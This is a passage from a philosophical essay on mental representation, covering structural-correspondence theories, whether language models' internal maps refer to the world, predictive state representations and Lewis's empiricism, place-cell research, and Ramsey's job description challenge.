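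If the mapping also pairs each state with a different thing and leaves nothing out on either side, it is an *isomorphism*. The philosopher Robert Cummins, one of the main defenders of the view, required an isomorphism for representation. That is a demanding standard, since a street map of Tucson leaves out the hills. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, recommends a weaker condition: the map has to match only part of the city's structure. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's definition is also weaker. According to Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, it requires the relations among the internal objects to preserve only "some aspects" of the organisation of the outside ones.

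### What a map can do

Lee and Calder, mostly following Paweł Gładziejewski, give four conditions for a structural representation. An internal structure must correspond to something that matters for the agent's task, guide what the agent does, and be usable when the thing it corresponds to is absent. The agent must also be able to detect when the structure and that thing don't match.

The usual example is the rat's map of its surroundings, but the house agent also meets all four conditions. Suppose it is in the kitchen and wants food it left in the bedroom. Activity spreads from *a* through *b* and *c* to *d*, which gives the agent a route before it moves. If someone bricks up the door between the hall and the study, the agent walks into a wall where it expected a doorway, and can then remove the link between *b* and *c*.

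This agent can plan, unlike a frog whose cells respond only while something is moving in front of it. When the house agent activates *d* while in the kitchen, the bedroom is not causing the activity. A theory that identified the referent of *d* with its present cause would get this case wrong, but under a theory based on structure, *d* can still refer to the bedroom.

A map can also be more or less accurate, and its accuracy helps to explain how well the agent does. With all three links, the agent can plan all 12 possible trips from one room to another. Without the link between *c* and *d* it can plan only 6, and without the link between *b* and *c* only 4. Each faulty map is wrong about just one pair of rooms, but more trips go through the door between *b* and *c*. Shea and others think that this dependence of success on accuracy is a large part of what makes it useful to call the structure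 a representation.

However, more accuracy is not always better. Millikan's beavers can tolerate false alarms, and so can a field mouse in an example that Johnson quotes from Cummins. A quick system that often mistakes crows for hawks may serve the mouse better than a slower, more accurate one. Accuracy explains success only relative to a particular task and the consequences of error.

### Too many matches

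The four states can be paired with the four rooms in 24 ways, two of which preserve the links. The second reverses the order, pairing *a* with the bedroom and *d* with the kitchen. The choice of pairing affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly links *d* to *a* instead of *c*, and so tries to walk straight from the kitchen to the bedroom. Its states now form the chain *d*–*a*–*b*–*c*. This is still a chain of four, so it maps the house perfectly if *d* stands for the kitchen, *a* for the hall, *b* for the study and *c* for the bedroom. The structure alone gives no reason to call the map wrong.

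The chain also matches four stops on a railway line or four consecutive days. Johnson calls this the *uniqueness problem* and separates two forms of it. An internal structure can map onto the same outside structure in several ways or, worse for a theory of reference, onto many different outside structures. A larger and less regular map would rule out many of these rival matches, but not all of them, and the mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that matches of this kind are very easy to find.

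Cummins accepted that content is never unique but denied that this does any harm. His example is the "Autobot", a toy car that steers itself through a maze. As the car moves, its axle pulls a card through it, and a pin following a jagged slit in the card turns the wheels. Each bend in the slit matches a turn in the maze. If someone inserts the card upside down, the car turns the wrong way at every bend, but the slit still maps perfectly onto the maze if left is paired with right. Cummins thinks the card contains the correct information either way up, and the car fails to exploit it when the card is upside down.

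He therefore distinguishes a representation's content, which includes everything it is isomorphic to, from its *target*, which is what the system is supposed to represent on that occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two. If someone gets around one town using a map that perfectly fits another, the target is the town they are in, and the map is wrong wherever the two towns differ.

But the target depends on the function of the mechanism that produced the representation, so Cummins still relies on functions to explain error, even though he removed them from his account of content. Johnson also doubts that the distinction between content and target helps with the Autobot. There is only one maze, and the card is isomorphic to it both ways up, so it is hard to see how content and target could fail to match.

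### Matches that the agent exploits

The more common answer is that a correspondence counts only if the agent exploits it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, draws on Shea to split this requirement into two tests.

One test of whether an internal relation represents anything is whether later processing is sensitive to it. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and somebody could probably map those differences onto some relation among nearby objects. But the differences don't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour.

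The other test is whether the agent's success depends on how well the internal relation matches the outside one. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids do not help explain how the frog catches flies.

The house agent shows how the tests work together:

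| Internal relation | Outside relation that it matches | Is later processing sensitive to it? | Does success depend on the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in colour between the agent's four cells | Differences in size between the rooms | No | No |
| Links between the states | Stops on a railway line | Yes | No |
| Links between the states | Doors between the rooms | Yes | Yes |
| Links between the states | Which view follows which as the agent walks | Yes | Arguably |

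The tests rule out both the railway line and the reversed map of the house. They rule out the reversed map because *a* becomes active when the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent's success depends on *a* being paired with that room. But this is a fact about what the state tracks, so tracking helps determine which state goes with which room, even in a theory that started from structure alone.

The last row of the table is harder because the order of the views matches the order of the rooms, so a map that is accurate about one is accurate about the other. Williams points out that a correspondence with one structure can be a side effect of a correspondence with another, and that only the second may explain what the system does. An experimenter could try to separate the two by swapping the furniture between rooms, which would change the order of the views but not the doors, and then checking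 whether the agent still found its way.

Requiring exploitation also weakens the view's advantage in handling duplicates. If success requires a history, as it does for Shea, a duplicate of the house agent is in the same position as the duplicate of the lamp agent. It has the right structure from the start, but its map does not refer to the house until some of its trips have succeeded.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

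Language models raise the problem of the views and the rooms on a much larger scale. A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Williams calls a model *text-bound* if its only contact with the world is through text. The structure of text partly matches the structure of the world, so a network that has captured the structure of text will also match the world's to some extent. This leaves open whether the network represents anything except text.

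Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment in 2020 to argue that learning the patterns among signals is not enough to learn what they refer to. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. The islander uses the signal "coconut" to talk about coconuts, but the octopus cannot connect the signal with them, even if its replies are suitable.

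Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would eventually be detected, for example if the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, drop this prediction because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version, the islanders might never detect the octopus. Many people will still feel that its messages mean nothing to it, so the thought experiment does not depend on the octopus being detected.

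Williams thinks the octopus argument is strongest if reference requires a causal or informational connection. The octopus has an indirect connection of this kind, since people sometimes use the word "coconut" when there are coconuts around. But they also talk about absent, past and imaginary coconuts, so the correlation is weak. Shared structure is another possible basis for reference. If the relations among the signals match the relations among the things on the islands, the octopus might have a map of a place it has never seen.

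### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have found good evidence that such matches exist, at least in models from a few years ago. They look for matches by treating a layer's activity as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit, then comparing the distances between these points with relations outside the network.

Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the resulting activity with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity. Williams describes the match as modest but statistically significant.

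*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, reports a similar result for places and dates. A linear probe, a simple decoder, could recover a landmark's location or an event's date from the activity of Llama 2 and Pythia models. Along certain directions in the space of possible activity, the activity for different events was ordered by date.

These studies show a correspondence, but the title of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper, "Language Models Represent Space and Time", claims representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that "red" and "orange" may appear together in text more often than "red" and "green". If so, a model that had learned only which words appear together would also have a map of the colours, just as an agent that had learned only the order of the views would have a map of the rooms. Researchers have to intervene to find out which structure the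 model represents.

### Turning countries into capitals

An intervention by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) bears on the first test, sensitivity to the internal relation. They gave language models a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to its current activity. This step changed the answer the model would have given from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

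The researchers then took the vector from the Polish case and added it to the activity in other prompts where the model was about to name a country. "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often the intervention only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers, without changing the answer. In 37% of cases it had no effect. It failed less often for some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

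This is decent evidence that the difference between the "country" activity and the "capital" activity matters to later processing. But adding a vector is not quite the same as responding to a relation between two vectors. Williams connects the two by supposing, in what he admits is speculation, that the network works out the vector from "France" to "Paris" and then adds it to "Poland". The result is also not evidence about colours, where the relevant relation is distance. Researchers would have to test each relation separately, and given the 37% figure, the mechanism seems more complicated than adding one reusable vector, even for capitals.

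### If Poland moved its capital

The second test is whether a model's success depends on its match with the world, and applying it requires deciding what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it at first. Most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw, and so does a language model that nobody has retrained. "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to answer questions, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

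Following Shea, Williams looks for the answer in the model's training. Training usually starts with *pre-training*, in which the model predicts the next token in existing text and the learning algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The standard penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token.

Suppose that 70% of the texts that name Australia's capital correctly say "Canberra" and 30% say "Sydney", and treat each name as a single token. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3 has an average penalty of

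−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

which is the lowest possible. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 is closer to the truth about Australia, but its average penalty is about 1.39. Pre-training therefore favours the model that reproduces the mistake at the right rate. True answers do well only to the extent that people write them.

Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training rewards the model for responses that this network predicts people will prefer. If the raters want honest and helpful answers, they will mark down "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because it is false. Williams argues that whether answers are true has then helped to shape the model, so its task can include giving true answers. The same internal map of countries and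 capitals might therefore refer to patterns in text after pre-training and to actual countries and capitals after human feedback.

One complication is that raters reward what they believe. In the Polish case, raters who had missed the news would approve of "Warsaw". One could argue that the training stabilised answers that raters accept, and that the truth mattered only because raters usually know it. This is the same kind of choice as between the lamp and the next reading. Williams can reply that the raters' beliefs are themselves responses to facts about capitals, so the facts help to explain which answers survived. That is reasonable, but it makes the model's reference to the world depend on the raters' knowledge of it.

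The task alone does not determine the referent either. A model that only predicts text might still use an accurate map of the world as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from a country's real capital and then adjust the answer to fit the writer. Or it might rely only on associations between words.

### An experiment that could decide

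Williams proposes a way to tell these possibilities apart. The word "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's internal space to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the word associations more closely. Whichever change improved performance more would show which correspondence the model exploits. For a model with only pre-training, better performance would mean giving higher probabilities to the tokens people actually write. For a model with human feedback, it would mean giving more true and appropriate answers.

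Chen and colleagues (2023) had already done part of this with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the models' activity when a prompt mentioned a city. Then they pushed the activity for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the values matching its real coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at identifying the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already performing about as well as they could.

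The result suggests that the internal map of the world affects the models' answers. Williams argues that because both models had only pre-training, the researchers should have judged them by the probability of their answers rather than by the truth. Williams also objects that they tested only the match with real geography. Pushing the activity away from Tokyo's coordinates could also have disrupted a map of word associations, and the experiment did not compare the two.

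### Structure or history?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that human feedback can connect a language model with the world, but they give history a larger role. They start from the *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A learner who had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could look up one string of symbols after another without learning what any of them refers to. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but those vectors seem to be connected only to other vectors.

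Researchers have used the word "grounding" for at least five different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only *referential grounding*, a connection between a representation and the thing itself, solves the grounding problem. Connecting words with other words leaves the uniqueness problem unsolved, because indefinitely many networks of words are equally coherent and something has to determine which of them fits the actual world.

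They argue that connecting words with sensory representations is not enough for reference either. Suppose millions of people had an implant that recorded everything they saw, heard and did from birth, and engineers trained a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would learn how the word "coconut" goes with the look and weight of a coconut. But it would still be learning from records of other people's dealings with the world, as a language model does. Its data would contain far more information about how the world is organised than a language model's, but that is a difference of degree. If this is right, giving a model images as well as text does not automatically give it reference.

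On their account, much as on Dretske's later one, a state refers to what it has the function of carrying information about. They treat shared structure as a second, complementary way for a state to refer. Their view is therefore closer to the teleosemantic theories than to Cummins's, though Williams shows that someone who starts from structure can reach much of the same conclusion. Both accounts hold that a structural match alone is not enough and that training on human feedback can make a difference.

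The difference may not be sharp. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that some models achieve reference in limited domains without human feedback. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is still unsolved. Fewer models are now limited to text. In a later blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have become more multimodal and more often work within systems that use tools. If such a system uses a city map to direct a delivery, whether the parcel arrives depends on the streets as well as on what people have written about them.

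### Models without a special format

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that a model is a representation with a special format, in which the parts are related in the same way as the parts of what it represents. Patrick Butlin rejects this assumption in *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2021). He takes his alternative from artificial intelligence, where researchers call an agent "model-based" because of what it represents, chiefly how the environment changes and what its actions would lead to.

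Suppose a second house agent has a list of entries such as "the kitchen has a door to the hall" instead of linked states. It can work out a route to the bedroom by going through the entries. A third agent has only habits, such as turning right in the kitchen, and does not represent where the doors lead. On Butlin's proposal, the first two agents have a model of the house and the third does not. This grouping seems right, since the first two could both find a new route if somebody moved the food.

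A defender of the shared-structure view could reply that the list does share the structure of the house, because two names appear together in an entry exactly when a door joins the two rooms. But any usable record of the doors would share structure in this sense, so shared structure would no longer distinguish a special format. Butlin's proposal is less useful as a theory of reference. The list counts as a model only because "kitchen" already refers to the kitchen and "door" to doors, so something other than its being a model has to explain why those words refer to those things.

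## The view that concepts are predictions of the agent's own experience

The word "kitchen" in the second house agent's list might get its meaning from what the agent would go on to observe. On this view, a concept's whole content is what the agent can expect to experience if it acts in certain ways. To think you are in the kitchen is to expect to feel a cold handle if you reach for the fridge, to see the hall if you walk through the door, and so on indefinitely.

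If the concept of a room is a concept of the views that various actions would produce, then a map of the rooms and a map of the order in which views appear have the same content. This account therefore removes the choice between the two maps, which the tests for an exploited correspondence left open.

### Doorknobs and sheets of paper

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the view its most careful statement in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* explains, he built it from what he called *terminating judgments*, which have the form

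(S & A) → E

where S is a present appearance, A is an action and E is a further experience. For example, if I seem to see a doorknob and seem to reach out and grasp it, I will seem to feel something hard and round. All three parts describe how things seem, because Lewis thought we could be certain about that and about nothing else in perception. The arrow stands for a "real connection", such as a causal one, that we learn about by induction. It can hold even if nobody reaches out, so Lewis did not think that objects exist only while someone perceives them.

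On his theory, a statement about the doorknob itself is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of such conditionals, each with "in all probability" before the E. "A sheet of paper lies before me" implies that if I seem to move my eyes, the sheet will probably seem to shift, and that if I seem to tear it, I will probably seem to see or feel torn paper. No number of tests proves the statement, but a few can make it practically certain. Suppose I think there is an even chance that the paper is real, and that tearing it would feel right with probability 0.95 if it is real and 0.01 if it isn't. If I tear it and it feels right, the probability that the paper is real rises to about 0.99.

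Believing that you see a table differs from believing that you are hallucinating one in what you expect to feel when you put out your hand. Lewis concluded that only a creature that acts can have knowledge. He also thought it meaningless to speak of a reality that no experience could confirm or disconfirm, even in principle.

### Doing without the hidden state

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) introduced a close mathematical counterpart to Lewis's conditionals, the *predictive state representation*. Its basic unit is a *test*, a sequence of actions and observations such as a₁o₁a₂o₂. The test succeeds if the agent takes those actions in that order and gets those observations. The agent's whole *history* of actions and observations so far, *h*, replaces Lewis's present appearance. The prediction for a test *t* is P(*t* | *h*), the probability that the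 observations will occur, given the history and that the agent takes the actions.

Nobody could store a prediction for every possible test. But in many environments a few *core tests*, *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, are enough to work out all the others. The agent's state is then just the list of their probabilities, and in the linear version of the theory the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum:

P(*t* | *h*) = *w*₁P(*q*₁ | *h*) + … + *w*ₖP(*q*ₖ | *h*)

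The weights depend on the test but not on the history. When the agent takes an action *a* and observes *o*, it updates its prediction for each core test *q* by dividing the probability of "*a*, *o*, then *q*" by the probability of "*a*, *o*", both of which it computes with the linear formula.

The lamp agent needs only two core tests, "wait and read bright" (B) and "wait and read dark" (D). Consider the longer test "wait and read bright, then wait and read bright again" (BB). For this test the weights are 0.846 and −0.144. After the first bright reading the agent's state is P(B) = 0.728 and P(D) = 0.272, so

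P(BB) = 0.846 × 0.728 − 0.144 × 0.272 ≈ 0.577

If the next reading is bright, the new value of P(B) is 0.577 / 0.728, or about 0.792. The original agent, which used Bayes' rule and the number *m*, would make the same forecast.

Every quantity in this calculation is the probability of some readings, and none refers to a lamp or a switch. Someone with a long enough record of readings could estimate the weights without knowing anything about what produces them. Two histories that lead to the same predictions count as the same state, which is close to how physicists define the causal states of a process.

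The main theorem of Littman and colleagues shows that this loses no predictive power. If a model with *n* hidden states describes an environment, a linear predictive representation with at most *n* core tests describes it too. Each test can be written as a list of its probabilities of success from each hidden state. For the lamp agent, B succeeds with probability 0.83 if the lamp is on now and 0.27 if it is off, so its list is (0.83, 0.27). The list for D is (0.17, 0.73), and the list for BB is roughly (0.678, 0.123). Any pair of numbers is a weighted sum of the pairs for B and D, so two tests are enough. By the same reasoning, at most *n* tests are enough for *n* hidden states, where each list has *n* numbers.

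Actions matter more in their own example. A system has five positions in a row. "Float" moves it one position left or right at random, while "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset produces a 1 if the system was already at that end. The chance of a 1 on resetting is 1 immediately after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. An agent that remembers only a fixed number of past steps can't get this exactly right. But an agent that knows the chance of a 1 if it resets now, and the chance if it floats once and then resets, always knows where it is in the sequence. For instance, the pair 0.5 and 0.5 means one float, and 0.5 and 0.375 means two. (This solution needs a nonlinear update. The linear version uses five tests.)

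The theorem shows that an agent can predict without explicitly storing a hidden state, but the agent's state may still represent one. The lamp's probability can still be computed from P(B), since *m* = (P(B) − 0.27) / 0.56. This is the same one-to-one relation that made the content of *m* hard to settle. The two kinds of model differ more clearly about conditions that affect no possible observation. A model with hidden states can include the colour of the wallpaper in a sealed room, while a predictive representation leaves it out because it has no test for it, which fits Lewis's view.

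### Knowledge an agent can check

Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of predictive state representations, gives a practical reason for confining an agent's concepts to its own experience. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argues that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. A large database may contain the sentence "birds have wings", but the system that holds it can't check whether that's true. People have to find the errors, so the database can't grow beyond what people can monitor.

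Sutton (2001) describes a robot that recognises doorways by sight but never learns from failing to get through one. He would give the robot a way to test what it recognises, because a camera alone isn't enough. A robot that can try to sit down and tell whether it has succeeded can correct its own detector for "sittable things" without anybody labelling the chairs. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008), a thesis that Sutton supervised, requires only that experience could check an agent's knowledge, so the agent could start with a good deal of it built in.

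*Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (Ring, 2021) proposes that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own stream of sensations and actions. On this view, "My keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will probably feel my keys. Most of the paper is a thought experiment that responds to the worry that this account fails for anything more abstract. It imagines a simple robot with a camera and a finger with a touch sensor. The robot can roll forwards or backwards, turn on the spot and extend the finger.

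Its predictions, which Ring calls *forecasts*, have the form

*f*(*s*) = E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ]

This is the total the robot expects to collect if it starts in state *s* and behaves in a specified way until it stops at step *k*. The total is the sum of the *c* values along the way plus *z* at the end. To forecast the distance to something it can touch, the robot counts 1 for each roll forward and stops when its finger would meet an obstacle. Since *c* and *z* can themselves be earlier forecasts, the robot can build new forecasts from existing ones. After several rounds of this, "there is a wall on my right" becomes a forecast of how long the robot could keep rolling forward while still being able to turn right three times, roll a little way and touch something.

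This means the robot can be wrong. If someone removes an obstacle while the camera is pointing elsewhere, the robot still predicts that it would touch something if it turned and rolled that way. That prediction is false even before the robot turns round. The same idea distinguishes the lamp from the prankster's torch, as long as the agent has more than one kind of test. If the lamp agent's observations included pellets, the prediction that pressing the lever produces a pellet would be true with the lamp and false with the torch.

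Ring chose every forecast by hand, built no robot, and leaves open how an agent would decide which forecasts to make. The thought experiment still shows that predictions about touch can come surprisingly close to the concept of a wall, but it doesn't settle whether they make up the whole concept. Sutton's argument is about how an agent keeps its beliefs accurate, and a belief can be about more than the evidence used to check it. Palaeontologists check claims about dinosaurs by digging up bones, but the claims are about animals that lived long before anyone could observe them. Similarly, an agent could fully accept Sutton's principle and still have beliefs about a lamp itself, which it tests against its experience.

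### Where the rat is, or where it will be

*Place cells* are rat neurons that fire when the animal reaches a particular spot, called the cell's *place field*. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978) that the cells form a map of the animal's surroundings and that their activity marks the animal's position on it. The cells do more than respond to the current view. Quirk, Muller and Kubie (1990), in *The firing of hippocampal place cells in the dark depends on the rat's recent experience*, found that most cells kept their fields when the lights went out with the rat already in the chamber.

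Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that a place cell's activity depends on where the rat is about to go. They borrowed a quantity that Peter Dayan had introduced in 1993, the *successor representation*:

M(*s*, *s*′) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(*s*ₜ = *s*′) | *s*₀ = *s* ]

The sum runs over all time steps *t* from 0 onwards, and 1(*s*ₜ = *s*′) is 1 if the rat is at *s*′ at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. M(*s*, *s*′) is therefore the discounted number of visits the rat can expect to make to *s*′ if it starts from *s* and moves as it usually does. If T is the matrix of its usual transition probabilities, M = (I − γT)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The representation is useful because multiplying each expected number of visits by the reward at that place and adding up the results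 gives the value of being at *s*. If somebody moves the food, the rat only has to relearn the rewards.

On this hypothesis, the cell for a place fires at each location in proportion to how much the rat can expect to visit that place from there. The house with four rooms in a row makes the consequences easy to calculate. Here is how strongly the cell for the study should fire when γ is 0.5:

| Where the rat is | It always walks from kitchen to bedroom and stops | It wanders at random | It wanders at random, with the hall–study door shut |
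|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Study | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| Bedroom | 0 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

A predictive cell should have a lopsided field on a one-way route, firing as the rat approaches a location but not after the rat passes it, and its field should change when a door closes. The field of a cell that only marked the rat's location would not depend on which way the rat usually walked or whether the door was open.

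Recordings from one-way routes favour the predictive reading. Mehta, Quirk and Wilson (2000), in *Experience-dependent asymmetric shape of hippocampal receptive fields*, reported that as rats ran along a track, place fields became skewed, with firing rising slowly on the way in and dropping sharply on the way out. The usual explanation is that connections strengthen between cells that fire one after another. This is compatible with the predictive reading, since such strengthening is one way a brain could learn what comes next. Experiments with barriers also gave some support. Alvernhe, Save and Poucet (2011), in *Local remapping of place cell firing in the Tolman detour task*, found that blocking a path changed the firing of cells with fields near the barrier.

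Later experiments with doors and barriers have given the hypothesis less support. In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity in a complex space*, Duvelle and colleagues (2021) put rats in four identically shaped boxes joined by swing doors that the experimenters could lock in one or both directions. The rats' behaviour showed that they knew which doors worked, but their place cells did not respond to the changes, and responded no differently to doorways than to other locations. This is much closer to what we would expect if the cells simply mapped location.

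*Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers in the absence of global place field remapping* (Widloski and Foster, 2022) may explain how the rats knew. When a rat pauses, its place cells often fire in rapid sequences, called *replay*, that trace paths through the environment. After the experimenters moved the barriers, the replayed paths soon went around the new ones, while the place fields stayed largely the same. Similarly, the house agent's state *b* still stands for the hall when someone bricks up a door, and only the link from *b* to *c* has to change.

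*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi et al., 2022) found that rats' routes around changing obstacles were more like those of simulated agents using the successor representation than those of the other simulated agents tested. Rats may well use something like this representation, but we can't tell from the routes which cells hold it, and the recordings with doors suggest that it isn't simply the place cells' firing fields.

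Even if the evidence had fully supported the predictive map, it would not have established Lewis's view, because the successor representation predicts visits to places. In the formula, *s*′ is a place rather than a sight or a smell. Turning it into a theory about experience would require defining each place by the observations available there and on the way to other places. Predictive state representations suggest how this might work. In the experiment with four similar boxes, walking in a given direction would lead to different things from each box, so the boxes could differ in their tests even if they looked the same from inside.

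### Numb fingertips

In *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948), Roderick Chisholm argued that statements about objects do not imply any particular experiences. His argument relies on the rule that if P implies T, then P together with any further statement M also implies T. Let P be "there is a doorknob in front of me", let T be Lewis's conditional about reaching out and feeling something hard and round, and let M be "my fingertips are permanently numb". P and M can both be true, and if they were, I would feel nothing when I reached out. So P and M together don't imply T, and therefore P alone doesn't either. Chisholm thought that someone could find a suitable M for any conditional Lewis proposed, because what we experience always depends on the conditions of perception as well as on the object.

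Lewis had already considered adding those conditions to the appearance S, as long as they also concerned how things seem. If my fingertips tingle and feel numb, that is part of the appearance, so a different conditional applies. This handles many ordinary cases, but it fails when the damage has no distinctive feeling, and one can usually imagine such a case.

Lewis's published reply relied on the words "in all probability". Suppose one person in a hundred has numb fingertips. The probability of feeling something hard, given a doorknob and a reaching hand, might be 0.99, but it is 0 if the fingertips are also known to be numb. These figures are consistent, so Lewis denied that Chisholm's rule applies to statements of probability.

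He was right about the figures, but he had also claimed that the doorknob's presence implies the conditional outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Chisholm's rule does apply to that claim. The figure of 0.99 also depends on how common numb fingertips are. In a town where an epidemic had numbed nearly everyone's fingers, reaching for a doorknob would probably produce no feeling, even though the doorknobs had not changed. Roderick Firth suggested in 1950 that such cases might be irrelevant, because the expectation of feeling something hard is part of what we *mean* by "doorknob", whatever our recent experience has been. This keeps the word's meaning the same in the town, but the experiences that people there actually have don't explain that meaning.

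W. V. Quine, another of Lewis's students, concluded instead that experience tests only sets of statements. On this view, "there is a doorknob" has experiential consequences only when combined with statements about fingers, light and so on. Lewis rejected this solution and wrote that his own kind of empiricism would be "altogether indefensible" if Chisholm were right.

The objection has less force against predictive state representations because they don't translate statements about doorknobs one at a time. Their predictions depend on the agent's entire history, which numb fingertips will have affected as soon as the agent has touched a few things. In this they are closer to Quine than to Lewis. The drawback is that no part of the vector is about the doorknob as opposed to the fingers.

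### A new sensor

To see that drawback, suppose that just after the first bright reading, a technician replaces the lamp agent's sensor with one that reads "dark" whenever the old one would have read "bright", and vice versa. The agent forecasts a bright reading with probability 0.728, but the true probability is now 0.272. The replacement has not affected the lamp or the switch, and most people would say that the agent's beliefs about them are as accurate as before.

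An agent that stores the flip rate separately from the sensor's error rates could keep the flip rate and relearn only the error rates. The purely predictive agent has no separate number for the flip rate. Its weights for the test BB, 0.846 and −0.144, depend on both the switch and the sensor, and with the new sensor the correct weights are 0.746 and −0.064. If its concepts are only predictions of readings, it seems to have lost its knowledge of the lamp because its own sensor changed.

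A defender can answer that the agent's environment includes its sensor. Langdon, Song and Niv make a similar point in *Uncovering the ‘state’*, a review of how animals represent the situations they are in. The rules that link hidden states to observations depend on the agent's abilities, so a light that signals food is not an observation for a blind animal. Ring accepts the consequence that knowledge is private. A robot with larger wheels would need fewer rolls to reach a wall than one with smaller wheels, so their forecasts of the distance would be different numbers. This is consistent, but it means the two robots don't have quite the same concept of how far away the wall is.

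A better answer is that an agent with richer observations could tell a change in its sensors from a change in its environment. Suppose again that the lamp agent counts pellets as observations. If a press has just produced a pellet, the lamp is on, so another press at the next step will produce one with probability 0.9. A new light sensor would not change that probability, but a switch that flipped more often would lower it. The agent can therefore learn, from its own observations alone, that its readings have changed while the pattern of pellets has not. Ring's layers might also help, since a robot with a new finger could relearn the bottom layer's forecasts about touch and perhaps keep most of what it had built on them.

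This reply works as long as something in the agent's experience stays the same. If the technician changes the light sensor and the pellet detector together, every prediction may fail at once, and the agent has no unchanged test left. It still seems natural to say that the lamp was on and that the agent had been right about it. A defender of the view has to say instead that the agent's concept has lost its use and the agent will need a new one.

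Lewis addressed the related problem of how two people with different sensations can share a concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1929 that they need only define their terms by the same pattern of relations among those terms and act on them in compatible ways. An agent that sees the lamp and another that feels its warmth could then agree that it usually stays the same from one step to the next. Quine later objected that more than one way of matching two people's concepts may fit everything they say and do. Lewis's answer also gives up much of the original view, because the two agents share a structure that includes neither agent's sensations.

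## The view that tracking alone refers to nothing

Someone who finds none of these referents for *m* convincing can accept that *m* tracks the lamp but deny that this makes it refer to anything. The sensor raises *m*, and a high *m* moves the lever. On the most sceptical view, a description of these causes leaves nothing for reference to explain.

### Detectors as relays

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that cognitive science has kept representations in theories that don't need them, much as Copernicus kept the solid spheres of Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy needed the spheres to hold the stars in position as they circled the Earth. When Copernicus made the Earth turn instead, the stars could stay still without support. Older theories in cognitive science, which modelled thinking on a computer manipulating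 symbols, did need representations. Many newer theories, based on neural networks and neuroscience, apply the word to almost any internal state that responds to something and affects behaviour.

Ramsey asks what such a state does that makes it recognisable as a representation. He calls this the *job description challenge*. If a biologist called a structure a pump but could say only that it absorbed a chemical, we would conclude it was more like a sponge. Similarly, if a state called a representation only passes an effect along from a cause, Ramsey would rather call it a relay.

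A theory of what fixes a state's content doesn't meet this challenge. A compass needle carries information about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it is a representation because a traveller uses it to find north. The lamp agent's number depends on the lamp much as the needle depends on north, but no one inside the agent reads the number as a traveller reads a compass.

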